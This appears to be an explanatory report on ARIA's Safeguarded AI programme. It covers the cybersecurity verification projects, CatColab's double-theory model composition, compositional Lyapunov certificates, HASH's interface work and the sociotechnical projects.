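ARIA put the two remaining technical areas on different timescales. TA1 is for long-term bets on theory and infrastructure, while the applications area funds teams to use "current capability". In its call of 20 May 2026, ARIA asked which security-critical systems teams could verify now. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann encouraged applicants to use whatever AI and tools they could get. ARIA's criteria for success include the specification, the strength of the proof, resistance to attack and prospects for adoption, but not the use of TA1's tools. ARIA also ruled out proposals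 that would produce only tools.

ARIA offered £20 million and eventually backed eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. The call set out eight-week cycles, starting in September 2026. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for one, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. The projects are due to end by November 2027.

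Cybersecurity is a good choice for quick results, partly because Dickson's objection is weaker there. A program is already a system of symbols, so a proof about it doesn't require a model of the weather or of human behaviour. Someone still has to write the right specification, which Ammann called "genuinely hard" in the letter. ARIA confined its claims to "pure cyber", attacks that work by sending data to running code, which it estimated account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It excluded deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels.

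For the same reason, these projects are a poor test of the theory. One of ARIA's suggested targets is a verified server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. Its developers need a precise account of concurrent processes, but they have little use for credal sets or for combining a model of an epidemic with a model of a grid. Some of the projects could in turn help the backend, which could adopt the proof checkers that ARIA also invited teams to verify.

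### Proofs for outsiders, and the missing guarantees

ARIA kept public deliberation and bargaining in the sociotechnical area and gave more weight to proofs that other organisations can trust. A regulator who receives a certificate has to know that it belongs to the system in use, and the owner may want to keep the details private. In the worked example, the operator could publish cryptographic fingerprints of its controller and world model, then give a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid V for them. The regulator could match the controller's fingerprint to the installed software and confirm that the 1% limit follows from the model, without seeing the model.

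ARIA acknowledged that such methods need further work before they suit systems of this size. The methods also do not check the model's assumptions. A regulator who cannot see the model cannot notice that a probability of 0.1 should have been 0.2, so an auditor both sides trust would have to inspect the model and vouch for the fingerprint.

The cancellation also removed the expected source of guarantees for the sociotechnical teams to present to the public, and ARIA did not name a replacement in version 2.0. Commercial AI models could calculate the risk figures once the TA1 tools are ready. The cybersecurity projects should have proofs sooner, and ARIA requires them to publish their specifications and proofs.

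But most of those proofs will not contain a level of risk for people to negotiate. In ARIA's example, a controller for a private network must let only authorised devices reach a given resource, and the proof either establishes this or fails. A citizens' panel could discuss who should have access and which threats the specification leaves out, but it would have little use for a societal risk curve or Nash's bargaining rule. Those tools suit the older applications projects better. One of these projects models pharmaceutical supply chains, where people have to weigh cost against the risk of shortages. ARIA was considering extensions for only a few of the teams on these older projects.

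ARIA had planned for the sociotechnical projects to end around September 2026, just as the cybersecurity teams were due to start. Without extensions, the projects would finish before the first of those proofs appeared.

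## What had passed from theory into software by December 2026

In August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. Phase 1 had been due to end in September 2025, so most teams worked well past the original schedule. The reference definition was due in September 2026, but ARIA still described it only as the area's "intended output". It did not name a lead author or any holders of Phase 2 awards.

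ARIA does not explain what it means by "closed". A project may close because its contract ended as planned, and its results can appear later. The University of Edinburgh's project on a core representation, led by Ohad Kammar, is a likely example. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), a list of the funded teams, describes a project, apparently Kammar's, that would embed other teams' formalisms in quasi-Borel spaces, a mathematical setting for probabilistic programs in which a random value can itself be a function. The paper *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (November 2026) credits an ARIA grant called Qbs4Safety, and "Qbs" probably stands for quasi-Borel spaces.

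The closures still matter to the other areas. Edinburgh's project seems to have been one of the closest to what ARIA wanted from the definition, a common core that other formalisms could fit into. Judging by their titles, two other closed projects were unusually close to code. The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification worked on categorical programming, and the company Hashberg worked on faster tensor calculations for verifying neural networks.

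ARIA was also due to decide around June 2026 which backend and interface projects to continue, but it reported no outcomes on its programme page that month. In November, ARIA's only open call was for cybersecurity, and its archive contained a single sociotechnical call. The second sociotechnical phase, expected around late 2026, had therefore not reached a public call. The archive also contained only one theory call, but this is weaker evidence about Phase 2, because ARIA could choose the lead author from the existing teams without a new call.

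### CatColab: one editor for many kinds of model

CatColab, a modelling tool built by the Topos Institute, is the best evidence of theory in working software. The institute specialises in category theory, and Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that ARIA largely funded its UK branch. Several people can edit a CatColab notebook together, mixing formal models with ordinary text. Topos demonstrated the tool in August 2025 at a Bristol meeting of 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme.

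CatColab is based on *double theories*, developed by the mathematicians Michael Lambert and Evan Patterson. A double theory describes a modelling language by giving its kinds of object, its kinds of link, and the rules for combining links. Causal loop diagrams, for example, have one kind of object, a variable, and two kinds of link, positive and negative. Two negative links in a row make a positive one, just as multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. If more rabbits lead to more foxes, and more foxes lead to fewer rabbits, the loop is negative and tends to damp any change.

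Programmers can therefore write one editor and add a language by describing its double theory. This is a modest version of Dalrymple's meta-ontology, but ARIA's planned handoff contributed little to it. Slides from the *Second Virtual Workshop on Double Categories* (2024) show that CatColab 0.1 already worked this way in October 2024, four months before ARIA invited proposals for the backend.

A later addition, DoubleTT, is better evidence that theory passed into software. Owen Lynch, a member of David Jaz Myers's theory team at Topos, developed it as a type theory, a formal language in which every expression has a type that limits how it can be used. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) credits DoubleTT with letting users build models out of other models. Working code therefore uses a result from a member of a theory team, although Topos does not say whether the theory grant paid for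 that result.

DoubleTT treats a model much like a record with named fields. A field can contain another model, and the user can require two fields to be the same. Topos gives the example of a food chain built from an existing diagram of a loop between a predator and its prey. To model foxes, rabbits and grass, the user imports the loop twice and states that the prey in one copy and the predator in the other are the same rabbits. The software then joins the two copies at the rabbits. ARIA wanted the backend to provide this kind of operation.

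Topos extended this to more languages in the next two releases:

| Release | Date | What people can build from existing models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | December 2025 | Causal loop diagrams and other languages whose theories contain no operations |
| 0.5 | March 2026 | Petri nets as well, joined at shared places |
| 0.6 | June 2026 | Models in every CatColab language, including stock-flow diagrams and polynomial differential equations |

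Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) uses an epidemic to illustrate the step to Petri nets. The existing model has places for susceptible, infected and recovered people (S, I and R). The user imports it, then adds a place for vaccinated people (V) and a transition leading there from S. CatColab can generate the equations, on the assumption that each transition happens at a rate proportional to the product of its inputs. With constants β for infection, γ for recovery and ν for vaccination, they are:

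- S′ = −βSI − νS
- I′ = βSI − γI
- R′ = γI
- V′ = νS

Adding vaccination to the model puts one more term in the first equation and a new equation at the end, and leaves the other two equations unchanged. So a small edit to the model makes a small change to the mathematics, as ARIA had asked, although this model has no proofs to update.

DoubleTT also lets people move between different views of one model, as ARIA wanted the interfaces to do. According to CatColab's design note *0002 DoubleTT*, the software translates both typed text and notebooks into the same internal form, which a single evaluator then interprets. A model should therefore have the same meaning whether someone writes it as text or in a notebook.

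Another note, CatColab's *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, gives systems of polynomial differential equations as a further example of a double theory. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) implemented this. Users can define sine and cosine, for example, by the equations sin′ = cos and cos′ = −sin, then import them into a larger model.

These notes partly serve as the reference definition. Each has a date and an author, and Topos does not expect anyone to update it as the code changes. That is reasonable when the mathematicians and programmers work in the same institute and can ask each other questions. A backend team elsewhere would need a text that stays up to date.

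### What CatColab cannot yet prove

An engineer could draw the controller from the worked example as a Petri net with four places (*normal*, *strained*, *failed* and *off*) and a single token marking the current state. CatColab can check whether a given state is reachable, which should confirm that the token can get to *failed*. But the specification allows failure in up to 1% of runs, so the engineer also needs a way to calculate how often the controller fails, which is missing.

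CatColab's random simulation could estimate this. If the transition from *normal* to *strained* has rate 1 and the transition from *normal* to *off* has rate 9, the controller becomes strained in a tenth of runs. If the transitions out of *strained* have the same rates, it fails in 1% of runs overall. A batch of 10,000 runs would usually contain between 80 and 120 failures, which is good evidence that the figure is near 1% but cannot prove that it is no higher. To prove that, the software would have to store and check the certificate V. Topos announced no certificate format or proof checker in versions 0.4 to 0.6, and no way to enter a probability as a range.

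The published examples are also small, such as three species in a food chain or part of the pathway by which a bacterium breaks down glucose. Topos reported merging 96 sets of code changes in the 97 days before version 0.5, a fast pace, but gave no results for large models or for trials with experts who are not mathematicians. In January 2026 it considered CatColab ready for "serious conversations" with such experts about what they needed.

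### A theorem for certificates, without software

Myers's team has also worked on a more general theory. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) starts from the observation that people don't agree on what a "system" is and don't need to. Differential equations, automata, Markov processes and Petri nets all let people connect small systems into larger ones and compare one system with another. Double categories, which have two kinds of arrow, can describe both the connections and the comparisons.

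Baez, whose work on modelling epidemics helped inspire the theory, thought the theory was "poised to play a big role" in the programme. Topos Institute's *DOTS from double theories* (2025) explains how it relates to the double theories in CatColab. So far the link is only mathematical, since Topos credits DoubleTT for CatColab's ability to combine models.

The theory has advanced further on certificates, but it has not become software. ARIA's planned library of composability results needs theorems for parts that affect each other. Capucci and Myers (2026) proved results of this kind in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. ARIA funded both of them, and Matteo Capucci leads his own theory project.

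Capucci and Myers built on a method from the 1980s. An engineer certifies that each part's outputs will meet one condition as long as its inputs meet another. To certify the whole system, the engineer checks that the output conditions, together with an assumption about the outside world, imply every part's input condition. Capucci and Myers showed that certified parts and certified wiring can obey the same algebra as ordinary parts and wiring. A program that connects models could therefore, in principle, connect their certificates in the same way. They also showed when a certificate for a coarse model carries over to a more detailed one.

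Their main new application is to Lyapunov functions. Such a function measures how far a system is from its resting state, and it falls as the system settles. Suppose, to take an invented case, that the error x of a voltage regulator follows x′ = −x + a, where a is an outside disturbance. A second regulator receives half of that error, so its own error follows y′ = −y + x/2. The certificates are x² and y², and they combine as follows:

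1. x² changes at the rate −2x² + 2ax. Since 2ax is never more than x² + a², this rate is at most a² − x².
2. By the same argument, y² changes at a rate of at most x²/4 − y².
3. Adding the two, x² + y² changes at a rate of at most a² − ¾x² − y², and so at most a² − ¾(x² + y²).

Without a disturbance, the combined error therefore shrinks to zero, and a small disturbance can cause only a small lasting error. The connection used up a quarter of the first regulator's margin. Capucci and Myers call the amount used up the slack, and their method requires some margin to be left over.

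If the second regulator received twice the first one's error, the term x²/4 would become 4x² and the simple sum would fail as a certificate. The pair would still be stable, and we could prove it by giving the second certificate less weight, because the function x² + y²/8 changes at a rate of at most a² − ½(x² + y²/8). An engineer or an AI agent may therefore have to search for suitable weights, but this is much easier than finding a certificate for the whole system from scratch.

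Capucci and Myers left practical implementations to future work. Their theorem for Lyapunov functions also concerns stability, whereas most of ARIA's specifications were to limit probabilities. They hope to extend the approach to supermartingale certificates, the family to which V belongs, and to properties of whole runs, such as "after every fault, the controller eventually returns to normal". The usual method for such properties adds a small automaton that tracks the property, then looks for a certificate for the system and the automaton together.

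The paper is a success by ARIA's measures for the theory area. Capucci and Myers thank Mirco Giacobbe and David Corfield, who lead two other theory projects, and cite Giacobbe's work with Alessandro Abate as a basis for the extension. But the paper contains no algorithm for a backend team to implement. In a 2025 reply to Baez, Capucci described the theorists' task as producing a toolkit for modelling and verification, mostly by combining existing methods. CatColab now has part of the modelling toolkit, and the paper adds mathematics for verification.

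### HASH and the interfaces

HASH, a software company, leads the interface area and is also modelling pharmaceutical supply chains for the programme. Its staff interviewed more than 80 people in the industry for that modelling work. ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview with the company's leaders, describes HASH's interface project, UHURA, as an attempt to make the theory and the backend usable by people without technical training. Dei Vilkinsons, the chief executive, said the hard part was choosing how much detail to show. A supply chain that appears to have ten steps may have 50, with 20 branches and several policies for escalating problems.

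Much of HASH's technology did not come from the theory area. Vilkinsons (2026), writing on HASH's website, said that ARIA's aims for the backend "closely track" software the company had been building for years. His examples include the query language HashQL and hgres, a database engine that records where data came from and how it changed. He has a commercial interest in making the match look close, but if he is right, it supports the concern that developers could build much of the backend without the reference definition.

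Vilkinsons also wrote that Petrinaut, HASH's editor and simulator for Petri nets, "feeds into" the programme's toolkit. CatColab 0.6 can import nets from Petrinaut as an experimental feature, so someone could draw part of a supply chain in Petrinaut and then join it to another model in CatColab. The import is working code that connects tools from two organisations, but Petri nets date from the 1960s and it does not depend on any new theorem. Tallinn University of Technology has an active theory project on Petri nets, but neither HASH nor Topos mentions that project in connection with the import.

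A shared file format also doesn't specify what the diagram means. Under the rule CatColab used for the epidemic, doubling the stock waiting at a packing line would double the line's output, but a real line has a fixed capacity. The two tools could represent the same places and transitions and still predict different shortages. ARIA had wanted a formal semantics to prevent this kind of mismatch. In the June 2026 interview, HASH's chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, said it could take a while for people to discover that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification". Two years earlier, ARIA had given the theorists the job of defining those terms.

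### The sociotechnical projects

ARIA lists six sociotechnical projects by title and team, without results:

| Subject | Lead organisation |
|---|---|
| AI that follows the law | Institute for Law & AI |
| Better formal models of society | Meaning Alignment Institute |
| Governance of organisations that develop advanced AI | Centre for Future Generations |
| Safety verification that preserves privacy | University of Birmingham, with the CISPA Helmholtz Center |
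| Combining people's safety preferences | University of Warwick |
| Public deliberation about AI specifications | AI & Democracy Foundation |

The Birmingham project has the most direct connection to the theory area, because Giacobbe is on its team and also leads the theory project on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. His certificates would suit private verification. In the worked example, a zero-knowledge proof would have to cover only a few inequalities about V. ARIA's lists show that the two projects share staff, but not whether the Birmingham team has used the certificates.

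Markus Brill's project at Warwick could get further without the theory. It uses social choice, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Suppose three equally large groups want the limit on failure to be 0.1%, 1% and 2%, and each prefers limits nearer its own. A majority then prefers 1% to either of the others, and engineers can write that figure in almost any specification language. A societal risk curve is harder because it sets a separate limit for each size of accident. Majorities may prefer curve A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the groups would need a rule for breaking the cycle. They would also need a language that can express whichever curve they choose.
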